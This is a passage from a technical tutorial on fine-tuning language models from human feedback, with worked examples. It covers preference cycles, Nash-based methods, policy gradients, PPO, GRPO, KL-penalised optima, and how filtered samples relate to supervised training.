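Each rater is perfectly consistent. But raters 1 and 3 prefer short to detailed, raters 1 and 2 prefer detailed to friendly, and raters 2 and 3 prefer friendly to short. Each of these preferences has a two-thirds majority. A score that agreed with all three majorities would need

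$$r_{\text{short}} > r_{\text{detailed}} > r_{\text{friendly}} > r_{\text{short}},$$

which is impossible. This is Condorcet's paradox from the theory of voting. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give a numerical example with the same structure. Most theoretical work on learning from comparisons assumes a formula like Bradley–Terry and therefore rules such cycles out from the start, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out.

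If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives the three answers equal scores and predicts that each has a 50% chance of winning in every pair, when the majority answer actually wins 67% of the time. The error is larger if the data is uneven. If nobody compares the friendly answer with the short one, the model fits the two remaining majorities exactly, with a score gap of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ for each. It then predicts that the short answer beats the friendly one 80% of the time, when it actually wins 33% of the time. Which answer scores highest depends on which pair is missing.

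Munos and colleagues prove more generally that when preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, the best-fitting scores depend on which outputs people happened to compare. They also prove that, with unlimited data from pairs drawn independently from some generator, the fitted model correctly predicts how often each output beats a random output from that generator, even though it may get individual match-ups wrong. So a reward score is best read as a summary of how an output fares against the other outputs in the comparison data, and it goes out of date if training changes which outputs it is up against.

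### Learning from a pairwise judge

A *pairwise preference model* avoids the problem by not reducing the comparisons to a single score for each output. It takes a prompt and two outputs and estimates the probability that a person would prefer the first. It is also trained by supervised classification on the raters' choices, but it can learn a 67% preference for each of the three pairs in the cycle.

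The difficulty is then to say what the generator should aim for, since every answer in the cycle loses to another one. Munos and colleagues treat the problem as a game. Two generators each submit an answer and the preference model picks the winner. They look for the generator $\pi^*$ that does best against its strongest opponent:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

This is a *Nash equilibrium*, a strategy that no opponent can exploit. A generator that always gives the short answer loses two thirds of the time to one that always gives the friendly answer, but one that gives each of the three answers a third of the time wins half its games against any opponent. That is the most any strategy can guarantee in a symmetric game.

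To train towards the equilibrium, their method, Nash-MD, repeats the following steps:

1. The current generator writes an output $y$.
2. A blend of the current generator and the frozen reference model writes a rival output $y'$.
3. The preference model estimates $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$. Subtracting one half gives $y$ a positive reward if it is the favourite and a negative one if it isn't.
4. A reinforcement learning update makes $y$ more or less likely according to that reward, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

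In a simplified setting with a separate probability for every output, Munos and colleagues prove that the method converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game. They also tested it on summarisation, using a large language model to judge the summaries. The best version beat an ordinary RLHF generator 59.8% of the time. Results depended heavily on the opponent used in training. A generator trained only to beat the original supervised model won 14.8% of its comparisons with the RLHF generator. They say the experiment was not meant to show which approach is better, since the two methods relied on different learned judges and they did little tuning.

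Self-play preference optimisation (SPO), which Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is simpler still. The game is symmetrical, so a single generator can play against itself. It produces several outputs, a preference model or a person compares them, and each output's reward is the share of comparisons it wins:

$$r_t(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_t}\bigl[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\bigr],$$

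where $\pi_t$ is the generator at step $t$. (The original uses a scale from −1 to 1, which makes no difference to the idea.)

In a toy problem with three options and cyclical preferences, SPO found the right mixture almost exactly, while training on a reward model always settled on a single option. On simulated robots with consistent preferences, SPO generally learned as fast as the reward-model method or faster. But when Swamy and colleagues flipped some labels at random, SPO did noticeably worse on some tasks. They attribute this to direct comparisons lacking the averaging that a reward model provides. They ran no experiments on language models.

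### How much do cycles matter in practice?

Cycles are easy to construct, but neither Munos and colleagues nor Swamy and colleagues measure how often raters of language models produce them. The disagreement in MultiPref doesn't show this either, because raters can disagree about many pairs without their majority preferences forming a cycle. Cycles seem unlikely when one answer is correct and the other fabricated, and more plausible when the choice is about tone or length.

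Mixing answers is also a questionable way to handle differences in taste. In the swimming example, each person gets their favourite a third of the time and their least favourite just as often. Learning which person likes which style would serve everybody better. Both groups also argue that a tiny difference in scores can make ordinary RLHF produce only one answer, even when many people prefer another, but this is mainly a danger when the KL penalty is weak or absent. A reasonable penalty for moving far from the reference model outweighs a tiny gain in score.

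Using a preference model also takes more queries. Comparing every pair of 16 candidate outputs takes 120 queries, while scoring each output with a reward model takes 16. So a developer who expects few cycles in the preferences has good reason to stay with scores.

Comparisons therefore don't have to become a fixed score for each output. Nash-MD and SPO do without one, although they still turn each comparison into a number before updating the generator, and that number depends on the competing outputs. Something still has to judge the new outputs that training produces, and if people are too slow to do it, a model has to generalise from the comparisons they have already made. Nothing so far shows that this model must be a separate network from the generator.

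## Why does raising the score call for reinforcement learning?

Suppose a developer has a reward model that gives answers A, B and C their scores of 2, 1 and 0, while the generator still writes them 10%, 30% and 60% of the time. The last of the four claims behind the pipeline was that raising the score of text the generator samples needs reinforcement learning. To test it, we need a measure of progress, and the natural one is the score the generator earns on average:

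$$J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x, y)\right] = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x, y)$$

In the example, this is 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.5. With only three answers, a developer could write out the sum, differentiate it with respect to each logit, and use gradient ascent to increase it. Real text has too many possible outputs for this. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{288}$ different outputs of 64 tokens, and each would need its own score.

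### Why backpropagation stops at the sampled text

We can't sample an output, score it, and backpropagate from the score through the reward model into the generator. Backpropagation tracks how a small change at each step affects the next, and it can't do this across the sampling step.

The sampler in effect draws a random number between 0 and 1. It writes A if the number is below 0.1, B if it is between 0.1 and 0.4, and C if it is above 0.4. If the number is 0.55, the output is C. If a small change in the weights makes A slightly more likely, the boundaries shift, but 0.55 still gives C and the score is still 0. The derivative of the score is therefore zero. At a boundary, the output jumps from one answer to another, and no derivative exists.

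The *average* score does change smoothly, because the range of numbers that gives A has grown. So the useful information is in how the probabilities change, which a single sampled text doesn't show.

### The policy gradient

The solution is an identity from calculus. The reward doesn't depend on the generator's weights, so the gradient of the expected score is

$$\nabla J = \sum_y r(x, y)\, \nabla \pi(y \mid x).$$

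Since $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, we can replace $\nabla \pi$ with $\pi \nabla \log \pi$:

$$\nabla J = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x, y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x, y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

The sum that was impossible to compute is now an average over the generator's own outputs, so a developer can estimate it from samples. Ronald Williams's REINFORCE algorithm, published in 1992, samples an output, multiplies the gradient of its log-probability by its score, and uses the result to update the generator. The algorithm doesn't differentiate the reward model, so the score could also come from a person or from a program that checks the answer.

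In the example, sampling A changes the logits of A, B and C in proportion to 2 × (0.9, −0.3, −0.6). Sampling B changes them by (−0.1, +0.7, −0.6), and sampling C, which scores zero, changes nothing. Weighting these by how often each answer appears gives an average change of

$$(+0.15,\; +0.15,\; -0.30).$$

We can also get the same numbers by subtracting the expected score of 0.5 from each answer's score. The differences, called *advantages*, are +1.5, +0.5 and −0.5. Multiplying each advantage by the answer's probability gives that answer's average change. With a step size of 1, the probabilities become about 0.13, 0.38 and 0.49, and the expected score rises from 0.5 to 0.64. The SFT step on B had lowered A's probability to 0.09.

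A and B gain equally at first because A's advantage is three times B's, but A is a third as likely. On the next step A gains more. The dependence on probability is also a serious limitation. Training can reinforce only answers that the generator writes, and if A had started at one in a million, the generator would almost never write it.

### How this differs from supervised fine-tuning

The two gradients look very similar:

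$$\text{SFT: } \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{data}}\left[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right] \qquad \text{Policy gradient: } \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[A(x, y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $A(x, y)$ is the output's advantage. Both methods change log-probabilities, and sampling B with a score of 1 produces the same change as the SFT step on B. But the policy gradient uses outputs from the generator instead of a dataset, and gives each one a weight that can be negative.

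Together, those two differences fix a problem with suppressing losers. Minimising $\log \pi(C)$ directly pushed hardest against C when C had almost disappeared. With a policy gradient, the generator samples C less often as C becomes rarer, so the average push against it shrinks. The freed probability also goes to answers according to their scores, not just to whichever were already common.

### Baselines

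Subtracting a constant $b$ from every score leaves the average step unchanged, because the probabilities always sum to one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[b\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right] = b \sum_y \nabla \pi(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

But a baseline makes individual steps much less erratic. In the example, the variance of a one-sample estimate, summed over the three logits, is 0.63 without a baseline and 0.25 with a baseline of 0.5. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the expected score as the baseline that minimises variance. That isn't quite right in general, and in this example a baseline of 0.94 would lower the variance further, to about 0.15.

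Baselines matter especially for reward models because comparisons don't fix the overall level of the scores. If the example's scores were 102, 101 and 100, the variance without a baseline would rise from 0.63 to about 5,500, and each sampled answer, including C, would get an enormous push upwards. The average would still be correct, but estimating it accurately would take a vast number of samples.

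### One score for hundreds of tokens

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out the usual formulation, in which each token is an action and the state is the prompt plus the text so far. The log-probability of an output is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so a single advantage for the output multiplies every term. If an answer gets a negative advantage because it names the wrong president, every word in it becomes less likely, even if the rest of the answer is fine.

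Averaging over many samples eventually separates the wrong name from the harmless words. Harmless words appear in both good and bad answers, so the updates to their probabilities roughly cancel, while the wrong name appears mostly in answers with low scores. Working out which words caused a score is called the *credit assignment* problem, and it gets harder as outputs get longer.

The reward model's score partway through an answer isn't very useful. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, took the score only at the token that ends the text. The scores at earlier tokens were almost always negative, even in an answer whose final score was +0.65. Training had fitted only the final score, so there was no reason to expect the earlier ones to be meaningful.

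A developer can instead train a *value network* to predict the final score from the text so far. If the prediction drops sharply after the word "Zuma", most of the penalty can go to that token. The prediction also serves as a baseline.

### PPO and GRPO

PPO, the algorithm that Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues used, combines a value network with a limit on how far each update can go. In outline, it works as follows:

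1. The generator writes outputs for a batch of prompts, and the program records the probability of each token.
2. The reward model scores the outputs, and the value network helps turn the scores into an advantage $A_t$ for each token.
3. The generator takes several gradient steps on the same batch.
4. The program discards the batch and the updated generator writes a new one.

After the first gradient step the outputs are slightly out of date, because they came from an earlier version of the generator. PPO corrects for this with the ratio $\rho_t$ of the token's current probability to its recorded one, and maximises

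$$\min\bigl(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1 - \epsilon,\, 1 + \epsilon)\, A_t\bigr).$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, if a token has a positive advantage and a recorded probability of 0.5, raising its probability above 0.6 brings no further gain. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability below 0.4 brings no further gain. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) points out that clipping stabilises training but introduces some bias into the gradient.

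Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, drops the value network. It samples several outputs for each prompt and calculates each output's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score from the output's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the generator writes C, B, C and A, with scores of 0, 1, 0 and 2. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.83, so the advantages are −0.90, +0.30, −0.90 and +1.51. According to *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026), GRPO differs from PPO only in this calculation and typically gives every token in an output the same advantage.

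Dividing by the standard deviation introduces another bias. Two outputs that score 1.00 and 1.02 get advantages of −1 and +1, so a difference that may be only noise in the reward model counts as much as the difference between a correct answer and a fabricated one. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) avoids this because it doesn't rescale. It subtracts the mean score of the *other* outputs in the group from each output's score, which gives −1, +0.33, −1 and +1.67 for C, B, C and A.

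Text generation may need very little of PPO's machinery. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) treated the whole output as a single action and used plain REINFORCE, with a moving average of past scores as the baseline. With GPT-4 as the judge, REINFORCE's summaries beat the reference summaries 70.7% of the time, against 67.6% for PPO's. On a dialogue dataset, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the win rates were 55.3% for REINFORCE and 32.0% for PPO. RLOO with four samples per prompt did better than both, at 77.9% on summaries and 64.1% on dialogue. Clipping affected less than 5% of each batch on average, and removing it did no harm.

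They argue that PPO's designers had in mind agents that start from random weights, where a bad update can be disastrous. A pretrained generator already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens, so its gradients are less erratic. This seems plausible, but the size of the dialogue gap looks suspicious. PPO's answers averaged 16.5 tokens, against 47.2 for REINFORCE, so some of the gap may come from a PPO run that went wrong.

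### The optimum with a KL penalty

The objective so far leaves out the pipeline's KL penalty. In practice, adding it means replacing each output's score with

$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

and running the same algorithm. Choosing $\beta$ takes some care. Ziegler and colleagues set a target for the divergence and adjusted $\beta$ as training went along. From the formula that Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, gives for their controller, $\beta$ could change by at most 2% at a time. He reports that developers now usually fix a small value or omit the penalty.

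The penalised objective has an exact solution. We can put both terms under one logarithm:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator isn't a probability distribution, because it doesn't sum to one. Dividing it by its sum gives one:

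$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes $-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ doesn't depend on the generator, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best generator is $\pi^*$.

With $\beta = 1$, the example's reference probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 are multiplied by $e^2$, $e$ and 1, which gives 0.74, 0.82 and 0.60. Dividing by their sum, 2.15, gives about 0.34, 0.38 and 0.28. Other values of $\beta$ give very different generators:

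| $\beta$ | A | B | C | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 1.59 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

At $\beta = 1$ the optimum still fabricates 28% of the time. Always writing A would earn a reward of 2 but incur a divergence of 2.30, leaving 2 − 2.30 = −0.30, which is worse than the 0.5 the generator would get by not changing at all. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters prefer B to C by odds of about 2.7 to 1, and at $\beta = 1$ training multiplies the generator's own odds of B against C by the same factor.

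### Why not sample from the optimum directly?

If we already have a formula for the best generator, it's not obvious why anybody needs to train one. DPO takes this formula as its starting point. But the formula assigns probabilities to whole outputs, and a generator has to write one token at a time. The probability of the next token under $\pi^*$ is

$$\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{rest} \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[e^{r(x, y)/\beta}\right],$$

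where the expectation runs over every way the reference model might finish the text after that token. To choose a single word, a developer would have to write and score many complete continuations for each candidate. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024) estimates $Z(x)$ from a few scored responses per prompt, but knowing $Z(x)$ doesn't help with choosing the next word.

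Another option is *rejection sampling*, which writes a full draft with the reference model and keeps it with probability $e^{(r - r_{\max})/\beta}$. In the example at $\beta = 1$, it always keeps A, keeps B 37% of the time, and keeps C 14% of the time. That takes 3.4 drafts per answer on average, which is manageable. (Best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of a fixed number of samples, is a related but rougher method.) But the average number of drafts is at least $e^{D}$, where $D$ is the divergence of $\pi^*$ from the reference model. At a divergence of 10, that is at least 22,000 drafts per answer, and the developer also has to know the highest possible score. Training does most of the computation in advance, and the trained generator then writes each answer once.

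### Can sampling be made differentiable?

The argument for the policy gradient relied on sampling having no useful derivative. *Differentiable relaxations* replace sampling with an operation that has one. The most common relaxation, *Gumbel-softmax*, starts from an exact way of sampling, which is to add random noise from the Gumbel distribution to each logit and pick the largest result. Picking the largest has no useful derivative, so Gumbel-softmax replaces that step with a softmax with a temperature $\tau$.

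Suppose A, B and C are single tokens and the noise is 0.5, 1.2 and 0.1. B then has the largest total of logit plus noise, so exact sampling would choose B. The relaxation produces a blend of 9% A, 55% B and 36% C at $\tau = 1$, and the blend is 98% B at $\tau = 0.1$. Both blends change smoothly with the logits. The program averages the tokens' internal representations using the blend's percentages as weights, feeds the result to the reward model and backpropagates from the score.

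A blend of three tokens is not readable text, and the reward model has never been trained on one. Its score for the blend may not match the average of its scores for real answers. The *straight-through* version uses the real token to compute the score and the blend only to compute the gradient, so the score is for a real answer but the gradient is still biased. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) notes that a lower temperature reduces this bias but raises the variance.

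*GRADE* (Nel, 2026) compared this approach directly with policy gradients. A 4-billion-parameter model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, writing at most 64 tokens. After 250 training steps, the straight-through version reached an average score of 0.763, against 0.617 for REINFORCE and 0.510 for PPO. The standard deviation of its gradients was 0.003, compared with 0.050 for REINFORCE.

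This is a real counterexample to the claim that raising the score *needs* a policy gradient, but there are several reasons not to read too much into it:

- The straight-through generator had moved to a divergence of 10 to 12 from the reference model, while REINFORCE had barely moved. So the comparison partly shows which method moves faster in 250 steps, not which gives better text for the same amount of drift.
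- The version without straight-through gradients had a standard deviation of 68, over a thousand times that of REINFORCE. Nel gives an argument that relaxation should always reduce variance, and this result doesn't fit it.
- The temperature only fell from 2.0 to about 1.8 during training, so the experiment says little about the low temperatures at which the bias should be small.

The method also needs a reward model that accepts blended tokens and shares the generator's vocabulary, and it uses more memory. A human judge or a program that runs code can't provide the gradient. Relaxations seem better suited to models that write many tokens at once. *Coupling Models for One-Step Discrete Generation* (2026) uses them to fine-tune such a generator, and describes the same choice between smooth gradients and fidelity to real sampling.

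### Is it reinforcement learning or Bayesian inference?

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, object to the claim for a different reason. They accept the usual algorithm but think "reinforcement learning" poorly describes what it achieves. The formula for $\pi^*$ has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence and $\pi^*$ as the posterior. Minimising the divergence from a posterior that one can't compute is a standard technique called variational inference.

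Their main argument is that without the KL penalty, maximising expected reward leads to *distribution collapse*, where the generator produces only the highest-scoring output. A better reward model wouldn't help, because even with perfect scores, any probability on the second-best answer lowers the expected reward. On this view, the KL penalty makes the objective about a distribution of texts, rather than compensating for a faulty reward model.

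Korbak and colleagues argue that a full distribution lets developers measure the model's uncertainty, and that the single most probable output is often poor. One could still object that for a factual question we want only the single best answer, and they partly accept this for tasks like translation.

They also point to a method that minimises a divergence without maximising reward. Generative distributional control (GDC), from 2021, reverses the order of the two distributions and minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi)$. SFT uses the same order, with the dataset in place of $\pi^*$. If the generator writes the samples, the gradient step becomes

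$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right].$$

In the example with $\beta = 1$, the weights on A, B and C are 3.43, 1.26 and 0.46, and the logits change on average by (+0.24, +0.08, −0.32). So A becomes more likely even though no output has a negative weight. Korbak and colleagues report that GDC gets results comparable to KL-penalised reinforcement learning, and conclude that the success comes from the divergence, not from maximising reward.

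That conclusion now looks too strong. According to Lambert, two Chinese language models, GLM-5 and Kimi K3, were trained by reinforcement learning with no KL penalty. In his own team's work on agents that use a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward, so they left it out. These systems mostly learn from rewards that a program can verify, which are harder to exploit than a reward model's scores. There is still a good case for the penalty when the reward model is fitted to human comparisons.

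The Bayesian view is most useful for separating the decision about which distribution of outputs a developer wants from the decision about how to get a generator close to it. If the only requirement is never to fabricate, for example, the target probabilities for A, B and C could be 0.25, 0.75 and 0, which removes C and keeps the original odds between A and B. But the Bayesian view doesn't remove the practical difficulty, because variational inference with $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$ still averages over the generator's own samples, and developers still estimate the gradient of that average with the log-derivative step.

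### Two meanings of "reinforcement learning"

Whether raising the score requires reinforcement learning depends on what the term covers. If it covers only policy-gradient algorithms such as REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO, then reinforcement learning is not required, because GRADE and GDC both raise the score by other means. Policy gradients are the default for good practical reasons, mainly that they work with real text and need only a number from the scorer.

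In the broad sense, reinforcement learning means any training in which a generator produces outputs, something scores them, and the scores determine the update. GRADE and GDC both fit this definition. In this sense, it is close to true by definition that raising the score calls for reinforcement learning, because the claim is about raising the score of text that the generator samples.

The difference between reinforcement learning in the narrow sense and supervised training can also be small. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) compares GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which samples from the same prompts, discards the failures and makes a supervised update on the rest. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, REINFORCE without a baseline gives every success a weight of one and every failure a weight of zero, so its update is the same as SFT on the successful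 outputs.

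## Can feedback be rewritten as supervised training examples?

Feedback can become supervised training data, although a ranking alone doesn't give SFT a target to imitate. Developers can use outputs that passed a check as targets. They can also label good and bad outputs by quality, train on all of them, and then ask the generator for a good one. Or they can have the generator revise an answer after reading a written critique, and train on the revision. A person or a model still has to judge outputs, and most of these methods work best when the generator keeps writing new ones.

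### Keeping the best outputs

OpenAI used a simple form of selection for several of its early instruction-following models. It called the method FeedME and described it as SFT on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that labellers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. One of these models was text-davinci-002, which some outside researchers had mistaken for an RLHF model. Its successor, text-davinci-003, did use RLHF with PPO.

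The loss is the ordinary SFT loss, averaged over the set $D^+$ of outputs that survive the selection:

$$L = -\mathbb{E}_{(x, y) \in D^+}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

FeedME needs no reward model, but people have to rate every candidate, and they may use the rating scale differently. If they give A (correct and clear) a 7, B (correct but rambling) a 5 and C (fabricated) a 1, FeedME keeps only A. The generator writes A 10% of the time, so people rate about ten samples for each one kept.

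A reward model can take over the rating. In outline, the method that Dong and colleagues (2023) introduced in *RAFT* repeats these steps:

1. The generator writes $n$ outputs for each prompt.
2. The reward model scores them, and the program keeps the highest-scoring one.
3. SFT trains the generator on the outputs that the program kept.

Related methods from the same year differ mainly in how they reuse samples and limit drift. ReST generates a large batch of outputs and fine-tunes on it several times, raising the score threshold each time, before generating a new batch. SuperHF adds a KL penalty to the supervised loss. *Agent Q* (2024) notes that without such a penalty, only the limited number of training rounds keeps the generator near its starting point.

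### How best-of-n changes the probabilities

Keeping the highest-scoring of $n$ samples is called *best-of-n*. Suppose the generator in the three-answer example writes four answers. C wins only if all four are C, which happens with probability $0.6^4 \approx 0.13$. A wins if at least one of the four is A, which happens with probability $1 - 0.9^4 \approx 0.34$. B wins the rest of the time, with probability about 0.53. If SFT fits these winners exactly, the generator's probabilities for A, B and C move from 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to 0.34, 0.53 and 0.13, and its expected score rises from 0.5 to 1.21.

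Best-of-n has no $\beta$, but the size of $n$ limits how far the result can move from the reference model:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{best-of-}n} \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \log n - \frac{n - 1}{n}$$

To derive the formula, suppose that every output is individually rare and no two have the same score. Let $u$ be the chance that a random sample scores lower than a given output. That output is selected if it is one of the $n$ samples and the other $n - 1$ all score lower, so best-of-n makes it $n u^{n-1}$ times as likely. The divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the selected outputs, which is $\log n + (n - 1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]$. The average of $\log u$ for the best of $n$ samples is $-1/n$, so the divergence is $\log n - (n - 1)/n$. Ties make the divergence smaller, so in general the formula is an upper bound. In the example, the bound for four samples is 0.64 and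 the actual divergence is 0.52.

The best possible generator at a divergence of 0.52 would have an expected score of about 1.26, so best-of-4 is close to optimal here. But the bound on divergence grows slowly with the number of samples, from 1.84 for 16 samples to 5.9 for 1,000, and reaching a divergence of 10 takes about 60,000 samples per prompt.

Repeating the selection takes far fewer samples than increasing $n$. If training fits the best-of-4 winners exactly, each new sample is distributed like the best of four old ones, so the best of four new samples is distributed like the best of 16 old ones. The second round therefore brings the probabilities to 0.81, 0.19 and 0.0003 with eight samples per prompt instead of 16. A third round matches best-of-64 with 12 samples. Real training never fits the winners exactly, but this is still a good reason to sample again instead of making $n$ very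 large. Without fine-tuning, a developer has to draw $n$ samples for every question, as OpenAI did with its web-browsing model WebGPT.

Every round also favors outputs that the reward model mistakenly rates highly, and the next generator learns from them. Selection also can't separate the good parts of an output from the bad. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* that SFT treats each token of an example as the only correct choice at that position, and that filtering changes this target only indirectly, by changing the data.

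### When filtering is a policy gradient

Suppose that a program or a reward model passes or fails each output, and that $K$ of the generator's $N$ outputs for a prompt pass. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes out how REINFORCE with a reward of 1 or 0 and no baseline relates to SFT on the successes:

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} R(y_i)\, \nabla \log \pi(y_i \mid x) = \frac{K}{N} \left[\frac{1}{K} \sum_{i:\, R(y_i) = 1} \nabla \log \pi(y_i \mid x)\right]$$

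The part in brackets is the SFT step, so the two updates differ only by the factor $K/N$. If A and B pass and C fails in the example, the remaining data is 25% A and 75% B, and an SFT step changes the logits of A, B and C in proportion to (+0.15, +0.45, −0.60). The policy gradient changes them by (+0.06, +0.18, −0.24) on average, which is 0.4 times as much because 40% of the samples pass.

For a single prompt, the factor only affects the step size, but over many prompts it also affects how much each one counts. The policy gradient weights a prompt by 0.01 if 1% of its outputs pass and by 0.90 if 90% pass. A developer who samples until each prompt has one passing output, and trains on those outputs, weights the two prompts equally. This raises the average *logarithm* of the pass rate, which puts more emphasis on hard prompts than the policy gradient does.

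The equivalence holds only when the samples are on-policy, meaning the current generator wrote them. SFT usually takes many steps on the same data, so its samples go out of date as the generator changes. Human demonstrations can differ greatly from what the generator would write. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) shows that SFT on a fixed demonstration is also a policy gradient, with a reward of 1 for reproducing the demonstration exactly and 0 for anything else. However, each success is weighted by one over the demonstration's current probability, so a demonstration with a probability of one in a million gets a weight of a million. The paper argues that these weights are an important reason why SFT generalises less well than reinforcement learning.

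In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) prove the same equivalence for filtered samples and test how much filtering alone can improve a model. They gave Qwen3 4B, a small open model, 1,000 puzzles in each of three planning domains and used a program to check its plans. In each round, they fine-tuned on the shortest valid plan found so far for each puzzle. After five rounds, the number of solved puzzles had risen by 196% in both block stacking and Sokoban, a box-pushing game, and by 401% in planning for Mars rovers. Progress was fastest in the first three rounds.

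They tested each version on the same puzzles that supplied its training data, so some of the gain may be memorisation. But the model also learned to find longer plans. In block stacking, the original model's plans mostly stopped at 20 steps, while the last version found many of up to 35. *CUA-Master* (2026), a project on agents that operate a computer, also repeats SFT on verified attempts, but then switches to reinforcement learning to get past a plateau.

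Filtering can be unintentional. Corrêa and colleagues point out that people who use a language model tend to publish the outputs that worked. When developers later train on text from the web, they train on a filtered sample and so, in effect, on a reward that nobody wrote down or checked.

### Good outputs that nobody refreshes

Often a developer collects good outputs once, from people or from another model, and never samples again. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that SFT on such data maximises a lower bound on the expected reward. They first write the expected reward as an average over the source of the data, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

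$$J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\, R(x, y)\right]$$

For any positive number $u$, it is true that $u \ge 1 + \log u$. Applying this to the ratio gives

$$J \ge \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[R(x, y)\left(1 + \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

If the reward is 1 for outputs that the developer kept and 0 for the others, training can change only one part of the right-hand side: the log-probability of the kept outputs, which is the quantity that SFT maximises. Lowering the SFT loss therefore raises a lower bound on the expected reward. The two sides are equal when the generator matches the source of the data, and the gap grows as the generator moves away from that source.

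Their example of the gap has two levers. Pulling the left lever succeeds half the time, and pulling the right lever always succeeds. The data comes from someone who pulls each equally often. Among the successful pulls, right is twice as common as left, so SFT produces a generator that pulls right two thirds of the time and succeeds on 5/6 of its pulls. Always pulling right would be better, but the lower bound for that generator is minus infinity, because it gives zero probability to the successful left pulls in the data.

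Qin and Springenberg attribute this shortfall to SFT ignoring failures, but stale data seems at least as much to blame. If the new generator pulls the levers itself and the developer again trains only on the successes, the odds in favour of the right lever double each round, from 2:1 to 4:1 to 8:1. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) similarly argues that training on successes alone keeps the generator close to whatever produced them, which limits progress until the generator produces new samples.

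Their own remedy keeps the old data and reweights it. They multiply the loss on each kept output by the ratio of its probability under a recent copy of the generator to its probability under the reference model. In the example, right pulls gain weight as they become more likely, and the generator ends up always pulling right. These ratios can become extreme for long texts, so in practice they limit the ratios.

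A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with this method on 1,000 worked solutions by Gemini, a Google model, scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Ordinary SFT on the same dataset scored 56.7%. The competition had only 30 questions, so the difference is three correct answers. The weights were also not quite the ones in the theory, because Gemini's probabilities were unavailable and the experiment used the starting model's instead.

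### Asking for a good answer

Filtering discards the outputs that fail. *Conditioning* keeps them but gives each one a label $c$, such as "good" or "bad", and trains on everything:

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x, c)\right]$$

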